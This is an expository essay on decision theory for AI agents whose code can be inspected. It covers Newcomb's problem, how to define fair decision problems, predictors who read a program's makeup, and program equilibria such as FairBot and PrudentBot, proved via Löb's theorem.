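# Decision problems for AI agents whose code, weights and reasoning can be read

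## What a fair decision problem is

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. Philosophers compare rival theories mostly on invented cases. Each case specifies what the agent knows, what it can do and what it stands to gain, and the philosopher works out which option each theory favours and how well agents who follow that theory fare. In some cases, a character rewards or punishes agents for how they think, regardless of what they do, and philosophers often set these cases aside as unfair. Setting them aside matters little for humans, because nobody can read a person's reasoning directly. But an AI agent is a program, and anyone with a copy can run it in advance, read its code and examine its internal states while it works. Payoffs that depend on how an agent is built may therefore be quite ordinary for AI systems.

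### Actions, policies and payoffs

An *action* is one of the options open to an agent at some point. A *payoff* is what the agent ends up with. Decision theorists usually state payoffs in dollars and pretend that the agent values each dollar equally and cares about nothing else. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the traditional way to compare actions, which starts from a table of actions against possible states of the world. An action's *expected utility* is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its state, and the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. Much of the disagreement between the main theories is about which probabilities to use in the average.

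An agent's *policy* is its full mapping from what it might observe to what it would do, including in situations that never arise. A chess program's policy, for example, covers its replies to openings that nobody has ever played against it. An agent's *makeup* is everything about it beyond its behaviour, including its source code, its internal states, any reasoning it writes out before answering and, for a neural network, its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Two programs can have the same policy but different makeups. For example, two sorting programs may return the same lists by different methods.

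### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case that sharply divides decision theorists, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe it this way in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already come and gone. She put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

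| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction. If it takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled box B. If it takes two, there is only a 1% chance that box B is full. The expected values are then:

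- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor could be much less accurate than this. With these sums, one-boxing has the higher average payoff as long as she is right more than 50.05% of the time.

The argument for taking both boxes doesn't depend on these figures. In each column of the table, whatever the predictor did, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. Philosophers call this reasoning *dominance*, and it can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study because he thinks it is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Two-boxers reply that their choice has no such effect, because the money is already there or not, and taking box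 A as well will not remove it.

The three theories disagree about this. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) contrasts the two older ones. Evidential decision theory favours the action that best indicates a good outcome, and causal decision theory favours the action that tends to cause one. An evidential agent therefore compares an expected $990,000 with an expected $11,000 and takes one box. A causal agent starts from some probability *p* that box B is already full, which its action cannot alter. One box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, so it takes both, whatever *p* is. The predictor expects this, so the causal agent typically leaves with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, under which an agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would give the best result. The predictor has a model of that procedure,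 and a good model gives the same answer as the original, just as two working calculators agree on 6288 + 1048 without any signal passing between them. So when the functional agent imagines taking two boxes, it also imagines that the predictor expected it to take two, and it takes one.

Evidential and functional agents agree here for different reasons, but they disagree in other cases. In one such case, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An evidential agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional agent smokes because the lesion contains no model of anyone's decision, and a causal agent smokes too. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this case mainly for its history. They think it is confused and recommend that philosophers drop it. Functional decision theory also has a gap, because it needs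 an account of what else in the world would differ if a mathematical function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory way to work this out from observation, and in Newcomb's problem they specify the answer themselves.

### Fair and unfair problems

One-boxers end up richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, but this counts in favour of the theories that recommend one box only if the problem is a reasonable test. As an informal standard for this, Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem *fair* when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand.

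They need some restriction of this kind because anyone can invent a problem in which a given theory loses. For any theory T, we can imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to every agent except those who follow T. T's followers get nothing, whatever they choose, so no theory can do best in every possible problem. Such a loss is also no evidence about how well T's followers make decisions, since their decisions had no effect on the result. If decision theorists want to rank theories by how much their followers earn, they have to exclude these problems.

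The definition requires accurate beliefs because an agent that thinks it is playing checkers when it is playing chess will play badly under any decision theory. The words "in the dilemma at hand" exclude a mind reader who pays people if she predicts that they *would* take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, which they are not currently facing. Her payment depends on their behaviour in a different problem, and she could use it to penalise a sensible choice there.

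A fair problem can, however, depend on predictions about the dilemma at hand. In a blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret unless her victim pays her $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She predicts perfectly, and she starts the program and sends the victim a letter only if she foresees that the victim would pay. Causal and evidential agents get the letter because they would pay, while a functional agent never gets one because it would refuse. The payoff therefore depends on the agent's policy, including what it would do with a letter that may never arrive. The problem is still fair because the blackmailer doesn't care why anyone pays or refuses.

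A decision problem is still unfair if it rewards the reasoning itself. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an agent who always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. This rule generally works badly, but the agent does well if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the agents who follow it and punishes everyone else. An agent who picked the same option after careful thought would get nothing. In Newcomb's problem, the alphabetical agent takes one box because "one box" comes before "two boxes". If the predictor foresees this, she leaves it the million, just as she does for the evidential and functional agents. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky hosted on Read the Sequences, draws the same contrast. Its predictor, a superintelligence called Omega, "only cares about your predicted decision", not how you reach it.

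In a footnote to the original 1969 version, Nozick added that the predictor leaves box B empty if she predicts that the agent will decide by a deliberate coin flip. An agent whose coin lands on "one box" then does worse than an agent who reasons its way to one box. Whether this makes the 1969 version unfair depends on whether flipping a coin counts as behaviour or only as a way of choosing it. Later authors mostly avoid the question by letting the predictor also foresee how the coin will land.

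Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out a gap in the informal definition. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of a functional agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The penalty depends only on actions, yet the functional agent loses every time, while other kinds of agent may escape punishment. Intuitively, this is no fairer than punishing agents explicitly for following the theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't know of a principled way to convert it into an equivalent test for a different agent. They therefore claim only that functional decision theory appears to match or beat its rivals in fair problems, if someone can make the notion of fairness precise. They add that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem where it loses. This search by the theory's own inventors provides some evidence for the claim but is far from a proof, which would first require a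 formal test of fairness.

### Does Newcomb's problem reward irrationality?

Causal decision theorists complained that Newcomb's problem was unfair long before anyone proposed a definition of unfairness. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be richly rewarded. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis answered the taunt in his title for his fellow two-boxers. He said that the riches "were reserved for the irrational", and that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million because there was no million to be had by the time they chose.

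Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must agree that a predictor can reward irrationality in this way, and concluded, with regret, that they need not. Suppose the predictor instead announces that she will leave the million for whoever she expects to make the choice that *evidential* decision theory forbids. An evidential agent who believes her has excellent evidence that this choice comes with a million dollars, so evidential decision theory recommends it. The choice would then be both forbidden and recommended, so no such predictor can exist. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which one-boxers can still think that their money proves something and two-boxers can still deny it.

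However, his proof only covers predictors who pay agents for their choice. A mind reader could, without contradiction, give a million to everyone except followers of evidential decision theory. Her gift doesn't depend on which option the agent takes, so neither option is evidence that the agent will receive it. Evidential agents can foresee the loss but can't prevent it within the problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use this difference between a choice and a theory to answer the older complaint. They write that Newcomb's predictor "punishes two-boxers", not rational agents. An agent may have no say in which decision procedure it runs, but they find it odd to add that it has no say in what it does. They also think the complaint begs the question. "This problem rewards irrationality" can explain why a theory already known to be bad does well once, as with the alphabetical rule, which gives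 bad answers in nearly every other problem. But using it against one-boxing assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

James Joyce gave the causal side's answer in 1999 as a conversation between two women, which Yudkowsky quotes in the Read the Sequences essay. Rachel took the extra thousand, while Irene refused it and is rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were Irene's type, but says she envies Irene's options, since Irene had a million within reach and Rachel did not. Yudkowsky objects that this would be a good reply if the predictor rewarded a gene, but Irene got the money only because of her choice, and Rachel could have made the same one. I doubt that Rachel or Yudkowsky can persuade the other, since Rachel means that she could not have made that choice *and found the million*. In effect, she wants a narrower notion of fairness, where payoffs depend on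 what an agent has actually done and never on what somebody expects it to do.

Schwarz takes the argument further with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, his critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares, he holds that an agent who can see the contents should obviously take both boxes and be $1,000 better off. Nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box still ends up with a million, but he thinks this shows only that irrational choosers sometimes fare better. The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* adds the case of a person who gets a reward each time he honestly believes the conclusion of a fallacious argument. The belief benefits him, but the argument is still fallacious. Yudkowsky and Soares could dismiss this case as unfair because the reward depends on an internal state, honest belief. They can't dismiss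 the transparent boxes that way and don't try to, accepting instead that the agent should leave the visible $1,000 behind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intermediate position, in which a causal decision theorist grants that it is rational to prepare for Newcomb's problem by becoming the sort of agent who takes one box, but maintains that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. This position is less awkward for someone building an agent than for a person who has to live by it, because the builder settles the agent's disposition before any predictor examines it. Yudkowsky remarks in his essay that an AI that two-boxes and expects to face the problem would rewrite itself to one-box, since access to its own source code gives it an easy way to commit itself.

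The predictor looks only at what the agent will do. If she had scanned a causal agent's brain, found causal decision theory in it and withheld the million for that reason, Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that she had treated the agent unfairly. They can set that case aside as long as it is far-fetched. But decision theorists in this tradition were already picturing the agent as software. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) opens by asking the reader to imagine being an AI that can see its own source code, memories and sensory data, and must choose what to output. A developer, an auditor or a rival program could read the same code. What should decision theorists do with the restriction to fair problems if other parties routinely read an agent's makeup and reward it according to what they find?

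## What an inspector sees and what the payoff depends on

An *inspector* is any party that examines an agent's makeup and acts on what it finds, such as a developer, an auditor or another agent. Whether a decision problem is fair depends on how the payoff varies from one agent to another, so being readable doesn't by itself make an AI agent's problem unfair. An inspector can read every line of a program and still reward it only for what it does. Another inspector might see only a program's answers, guess from their style which company built it, and reward only that company's programs.

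### A formal test

U(*p*) is the expected payoff of a program *p* in a decision problem, averaged over any chance events in the setup. Two programs have the same policy if they would respond identically to anything they might observe. The problem passes the test if U(*p*) = U(*q*) for every pair of programs *p* and *q* with the same policy, and fails otherwise.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Fair problem class*, puts the same idea in words, saying that payoffs may depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on its algorithm. An offer of $10 for choosing X is therefore unfair if the agent gets the money only when it chose X *because* X comes earlier in the alphabet. A program that sorts its options alphabetically and a table that lists the same answers have the same policy, but only the sorting program gets paid.

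If a problem passes the formal test, its payoffs fit the form U(*p*) = V(policy of *p*), with the same function V for every program. All agents then face the same ranking of policies, so it makes sense to ask which decision theory leads to the top-ranked policy. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an essay from academic philosophy, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for appealing to a class of fair problems without defining it or explaining why it is interesting. The test offers a definition, and the shared ranking is a reason to be interested in the class.

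*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) defines decision problems in terms of the agent's policy, without any reference to its code. The agent chooses a policy π₀, which here is a probability for each action. Other parts of the environment, called dependants, respond to that policy, and each dependant *j* has a function F_j such that π_j = F_j(π₀). If F_j leaves the policy unchanged, the dependant is in effect a copy of the agent. The framework doesn't distinguish an exact copy from a differently built agent that acts the same way in all relevant situations. It also can't express a problem whose payoff depends on features of the code that don't affect the policy.

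In Newcomb's problem, such a policy is a single number *q*, the probability that the agent takes only box B. If the predictor fills box B with probability F(*q*), then

U = F(*q*) × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000.

For a predictor who runs one copy of the agent and trusts the result, F(*q*) = *q*. For Nozick's original predictor, who leaves the box empty for agents who decide by flipping a coin, F(1) = 1 and F(*q*) = 0 for every smaller *q*. She passes the test too, because the probabilities are part of the policy. She would fail it if she also left the box empty for a program that flips a coin and then takes one box however it lands.

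Comparing policies also avoids a difficulty that *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* raises about comparing algorithms. Its example is a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever ours prints none, and omits it wherever ours prints one. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign has the opposite meaning in that country, and different things if it has the same meaning. The essay concludes that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs until someone interprets its inputs and outputs. But a decision problem comes with an interpretation, because its rules specify which outputs count as taking one box.

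In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares never say what kind of dependence they mean when they write that an outcome "depends only on" behaviour. A causal decision theorist can insist that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. The formal test avoids the phrase by swapping whole programs in and out of the same problem. All programs that reliably take one box do equally well, so Newcomb's problem passes as fair. The causal theorist can accept this and still take both boxes, so the test doesn't settle who is right about Newcomb's problem.

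It also passes some problems that look unfair. It passes the game that punishes anyone who does what a copy of a functional agent does, because the penalty depends only on the act. A worse case is possible because a policy covers every problem an agent might face. Suppose a mind reader withholds $1,000,000 from followers of causal decision theory, and identifies them only by how they would act across all possible decision problems. She treats any two programs with the same policy alike, so this problem passes too.

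Yudkowsky and Soares exclude her with the words "in the dilemma at hand". The formal test needs a similar clause to match their definition. The narrower test requires that two programs receive the same payoff whenever they respond the same way to every observation that can come up in the problem, including anything the predictor shows to a copy, even if they respond differently to other observations.

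### Access and dependence

*Access* is what the inspector can examine, and *dependence* is what the payoff varies with. An inspector can't treat two programs differently unless her access lets her tell them apart, but she may ignore most of what she could see. Suppose she has a neural network's weights, runs a copy on a sealed computer, gives it Newcomb's problem and fills the box according to its answer. She has complete access to the network's makeup, yet the payoff depends only on what the network does. If the developer kept the weights secret, she couldn't use this method and might turn to a cruder one, such as guessing from the company's reputation.

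Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, shows that changing what the payoff depends on can matter a lot even when what an inspector sees stays the same. He studies an agent that picks whichever action it expects to earn the highest score from an overseer. The overseer knows everything the agent knows and bases the score on her estimate of how much good the action did. He compares two versions of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time.

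In one version, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made. She then learns nothing more about the result from the action, and she bases her score only on the money. Each agent follows its own decision theory, so a causal agent takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one. In the other version, somebody invests the money out of her sight, so she has to estimate the amount from the action alone. An evidential overseer estimates $900,000 if the agent takes one box and $101,000 if it takes two. A causal overseer, who treats the contents of the box as fixed, scores taking both boxes $1,000 higher. The action directly causes the score in this version, so causal and evidential agents both do whatever the overseer's theory favours.

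In both versions, the overseer doesn't care how the agent is built. Scoring the action instead of the money is enough to change whose decision theory governs the agent's behaviour.

A payoff can also depend on an agent's makeup when there is no inspector. In the smoking lesion problem, two people with the same policy have very different chances of cancer if only one of them has the arterial lesion. Whether this counts as a failure of the test depends on whether we treat the artery as part of the agent or part of its surroundings. This choice is usually easier for software because the designer can list the files that make up the program.

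### What a payoff can depend on

The table gives an example of each main possibility. The third column applies the formal test to full policies, and the last uses Yudkowsky and Soares's definition.

| The payoff depends on | Example | Same policy, same payoff? | Fair for Yudkowsky and Soares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | $10 for choosing X, nothing for Y | Yes | Yes |
| The policy in this problem | A blackmailer writes only to people who would pay | Yes | Yes |
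| Behaviour in other problems | A predictor pays people who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, which they are not facing | Yes | No |
| Reasons or internal states | $10 for choosing X because it comes first in the alphabet | No | No |
| The exact code | Payment only if the program's file matches a stored fingerprint, or *hash* | No | No |

The third row is the most disputed. In *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post that defends functional decision theory, a predictor called Omega pays $1,000,000 to anyone it expects to turn down $1,000. A second predictor, Omicron, also offers $1,000, but it pays the million to anyone who would take the $1,000 from Omega. A functional agent who would refuse Omega's $1,000 gets only $1,000 from Omicron, while a causal agent gets $1,001,000. The post argues that the functional agent loses only because Omicron deceives its simulated copy of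 the agent into thinking it is dealing with Omega. If the copy knew that Omicron might be running it, it would take the money, and the functional agent would also get $1,001,000.

The discussion below the post raises a problem with this reply. Suppose Omega's stakes are only $1 and $1,000, Omicron's are $1 million and $1 billion, and the agent thinks it could be facing either one. If it cares equally about both cases, it should take Omega's dollar, because the possible billion far outweighs the thousand. Its best answer to Omega then depends on what other predictors might be around and how likely they are, so nobody can say what a decision theory recommends in Omega's problem alone. This is a better reason for the words "in the dilemma at hand" than the feeling that Omicron is cheating, because without those words there are no separate problems on which to compare theories.

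The table also distinguishes too sharply between payoffs that depend on a program's behaviour in other problems and payoffs that depend on its reasons. An inspector can test whether a program chooses alphabetically by running a copy with the options renamed, without reading its code. If "one box" and "two boxes" become "box B alone" and "all the boxes", an alphabetical program switches to taking both, while a program that picks whichever option yields the million still takes one. A reward based on this test depends on what the program does when the labels change. The inspector needs to look inside only if two programs make the same choices under every set of labels and she still wants to pay them differently.

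### Makeup as a target and makeup as evidence

Many inspectors would look at an agent's makeup to learn how it will behave. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes predictors who use this sort of evidence without running anything that resembles the person's reasoning. In one example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows only which country a person comes from. In another, she has painted one of the boxes in the person's favourite colour.

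In a software version, a predictor keeps records on two families of language models, each trained by one developer from a common starting point. Her records show that 95% of the models in family A take one box, but only 10% of those in family B do. She reads the family name off the file and fills box B only for models from family A. Suppose a program from each family always takes one box, and the two have the same policy in everything else.

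| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Family B | $0 | $1,000 |

The program from family A gets $1,000,000 and the program from family B gets nothing. The predictor meant to pay one-boxers regardless of their makeup, but she misread the one from family B, so the problem still fails the formal test by the full $1,000,000.

She is still right 92.5% of the time if she meets equal numbers from each family. One-boxers leave with about $905,000 on average and two-boxers with about $54,000, but in each row of the table taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, and no model can fill its box by choosing differently. A causal agent therefore takes both. An evidential agent does the same if it knows its own family, since its choice then gives it no further evidence about the box. The essay argues that a functional agent would also take both, because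 it would treat the link as only a statistical correlation. That could change if the models in a family share a decision procedure, because the predictor's records would then partly be records of that procedure's output.

Suppose a patron wants family A to prosper and doesn't care how many boxes a model takes. He fills the box for exactly the same models as the predictor does, so the payoffs match in every case. But the predictor uses the family name as evidence about behaviour, while the patron rewards models for belonging to family A. If both saw a reliable recording of the program from family B taking one box, the predictor would fill that program's box next time and the patron would not.

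Better evidence makes the predictor's mistakes rarer but doesn't always make them equally likely for every program. Let *e*(*p*) be the chance that she misreads program *p*. A program that takes one box has an expected payoff of (1 − *e*(*p*)) × $1,000,000. If she misreads every program 1% of the time, as in the standard Newcomb's problem, programs with the same policy still have the same expected payoff. The problem therefore passes the test, and the predictor is fair despite being imperfect. She is unfair when her error rate differs between programs with the same policy. Suppose she misreads 1% of programs that write out their reasoning clearly and 10% of those that don't. The expected payoff is then $990,000 for one-boxers that write out their reasoning clearly and $900,000 for other one-boxers. Any method that reads internal states can have uneven error rates like these, including *probes*,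 which are small classifiers that read a property off a neural network's activations.

If an inspector misreads some agents more often than others, the best policy can differ between agents. Yudkowsky and Soares work through the blackmail case with a blackmailer who sometimes writes by mistake to agents who would refuse. An agent who would pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse loses $1,000,000 whenever the blackmailer makes this mistake, so the two policies cost the same on average at an error rate of 0.1%. If the blackmailer misreads one program 0.09% of the time and another 0.11% of the time, refusing costs the first $900 on average and the second $1,100, so the first should refuse and the second should pay.

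### Whether honest mistakes make a problem unfair

One might call the family-based predictor fair because her *aim* is to pay for behaviour. This fits the ordinary thought that she made a mistake and the patron showed favouritism. But it counts a problem as fair even though nothing the program does in it can fill the box. It also requires inspectors to have clear aims. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a series of cases. At one end, a physical process influences both people's choices and the contents of the box. At the other, an agent looks at the process and fills the box accordingly. In between are agents who only partly understand what they are doing. The series is meant as an objection to functional decision theory, which has to switch its advice somewhere in it. Defining fairness by aims leads to the same trouble, since somewhere in the series there has to start being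 somebody who wants to pay for behaviour. An automated classifier that sorts models by family could fall almost anywhere in the series.

Another proposal is to average the errors out. If we average over all the programs that share a policy, every problem passes the test, because each policy then has a single average payoff. Even problems in which a mind reader openly pays agents for their makeup would pass. This average would also hide that the models in the example gain nothing by taking one box. Averaging over the different inspectors that a program may meet is more sensible. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* does something similar with openly unfair problems. It pairs each problem that gives $1,000,000 to causal agents with one that gives it to functional agents, and with equal weights the two cancel. Honest mistakes cancel in this way only if inspectors err in different directions. If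 all the inspectors consult the same records, the one-boxer from family B loses with every one of them.

The *strict* test requires equal expected payoffs for equal policies. It doesn't depend on anyone's aims or on a choice of weights, but few real inspectors would pass it. Almost any practical way of predicting a program will work a little better on some designs than on others, and if a difference of one dollar is enough to fail, few problems other than thought experiments count as fair.

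The strict test seems the best of these definitions, provided that people who use it also state how badly a problem fails it. They can do this by comparing the largest payoff gap between programs with the same policy to what a program gains by behaving differently. With the predictor who misreads unclear programs more often, the gap between one-boxers is $90,000, but taking one box still gains a clear program $979,000 and an unclear one $799,000, so advice that assumes a fair problem works well for both. With the family-based predictor, the gap is $1,000,000 and taking one box loses $1,000, so the same advice is useless. The inspector's aim still matters in practice to the program from family B, because it can persuade the predictor by giving her better evidence of how it will act, but the same evidence would not change the patron's decision.

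## Programs that cooperate when they can prove or simulate cooperation

In a *program game*, the players inspect each other, whereas the inspectors described so far only hand out payoffs. Each player submits a program, which receives the other player's source code as input and then chooses an action. Researchers call the study of such games *open-source game theory*. A program could reward or punish its opponent for any detail of the opponent's code, but researchers have focused much of their work on programs that read the code only to work out what the opponent will do.

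### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more in both columns, so two players who each look after themselves get 1 apiece, although both would prefer to get 3.

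In the program version, X(Y) is the action that program X chooses after reading program Y. If the players submit X and Y, the first player gets the payoff for playing X(Y) against Y(X). Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium* in 2004. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a pair of programs such that neither player can earn more by replacing only their own. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, but so are two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. A player who replaces their copy with any other program faces defection and gets at most 1.

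Tennenholtz used comparisons of this kind to prove what game theorists call a *folk theorem*. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer state it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), the theorem is roughly that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what the others could hold them down to, which is 1 here. The payoffs can be very unequal. In Filan's 2026 interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, they average 1.8 and 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second player's program would defect against any other program.

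These equilibria are fragile because a single extra space in one player's code turns cooperation into defection. A more robust program would have to recognise a cooperative opponent no matter how the opponent's code was written. The first successful design relied on a theorem from logic.

### Löb's theorem

*Peano arithmetic* (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, so logicians can encode them as numbers. PA can then express statements such as "X cooperates with Y" and "PA has a proof of φ". Logicians abbreviate the second statement as □φ and write PA ⊢ φ when PA actually proves φ.

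One might expect PA to prove □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ is true", for every statement φ. Löb's theorem rules this out:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

In other words, PA can prove "if PA proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can prove φ itself. For example, if φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that PA never proves 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

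The proof of Löb's theorem starts from the assumption that PA proves □φ → φ. It then uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which is equivalent in PA to "if ψ is provable, then φ".

1. If PA has a proof of ψ, it can check that proof, so it also proves □ψ.
2. From ψ and □ψ together, PA proves φ. PA can carry out this argument itself, so PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
3. Adding the assumption gives PA ⊢ □ψ → φ.
4. This is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ, and hence also □ψ.
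5. By step 3, PA proves φ.

### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines a program called FairBot, which cooperates with a program X if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. FairBot can refer to its own code by a standard programming trick. No program can decide in general whether such a proof exists, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check only proofs up to some length.

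FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*.

Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and it might seem that this circular dependence would lead both to defect. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

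1. By the first program's definition, □B → A.
2. By the second program's definition, □A → B.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Putting these together, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. PA can verify all of this, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed and both programs cooperate. This is also a program equilibrium. If a player replaces their FairBot with a program that defects, the other FairBot defects too and the player gets 1 instead of 3.

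Two FairBots cooperate, even though mutual defection would seem just as consistent, because each looks for a proof that the other cooperates and defects only if it finds none. Oesterheld points out to Filan that the argument also works with the labels swapped, so two programs that defect if they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect. The designer therefore has to make the program look for a proof of the good outcome.

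### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 by cooperating with CooperateBot when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, and illustrate it with a person with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make the person sicker, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

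PrudentBot avoids this by adding a second condition. It cooperates with X only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and collects 5. FairBot passes both conditions:

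1. DefectBot defects against FairBot, and PA proves this.
2. If PA is consistent, it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can't complete this step because it can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 can.
3. PrudentBot's second condition therefore holds, and PA can verify that it does. So PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it.
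4. FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot exactly when PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with it.
5. This is the same circle as with two FairBots, so by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate.

Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason, since PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. If the second condition used plain PA, PrudentBot couldn't cooperate with a copy of itself.

Researchers call contests between programs like these *modal combat*. The table gives the payoff to the program in each row.

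| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column. But Oesterheld warns in the interview that an unconditional cooperator can be bait. An opponent might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. PrudentBot earns 2 more than FairBot against the first and 2 less against the second, so exploiting CooperateBot raises the expected payoff only if CooperateBots are more common than programs of the second kind. Oesterheld would therefore exploit a rock with "cooperate" written on it, but would be more careful with a program from somebody who knows the literature.

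### Modal agents ignore how their opponents are written

FairBot and PrudentBot are both *modal agents*, named after modal logic, which deals with operators like □. A modal agent's action depends only on which statements about its opponent's behaviour are provable. These statements may be about how the opponent acts towards the agent itself or towards certain simpler modal agents, such as DefectBot.

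Barasz and colleagues prove that modal agents treat two opponents alike if PA can prove that they always act alike. Suppose PA proves that Y and Z take the same action against every program. Then any proof that Y cooperates with some program can be extended to a proof that Z does, and vice versa. The modal agent's conditions are therefore true of both or of neither, so it takes the same action against each. Philosophers and logicians call a rule *extensional* if it responds only to what a program does, and *intensional* (with an s) if it responds to how the program is written or how it computes its answer. Modal agents are extensional, provided the match in behaviour is provable.

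FairBots can therefore cooperate even if different people write them in different programming languages. They can also cooperate when they search for proofs in different axiom systems, as long as both systems share a core in which the Löbian argument works.

A program called JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot cooperates in exactly the same cases, so the two have the same policy. But they get different payoffs against an opponent that compares source code and cooperates only with FairBot's exact file. FairBot and this opponent both cooperate and get 3. JustBot also cooperates, because the opponent would cooperate with FairBot, but the opponent defects and JustBot gets 0. This game fails the formal test of fairness because two programs with the same policy get different payoffs. Modal agents avoid this problem because they cannot treat the two programs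 differently.

Extensional opponents can still be unfair under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness, which allows payoffs to depend only on behaviour in the dilemma at hand. For example, CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate with PrudentBot, but CooperateBot gets 0 and FairBot gets 3. This is because PrudentBot's choice also depends on what each would do against DefectBot, which is a separate game.

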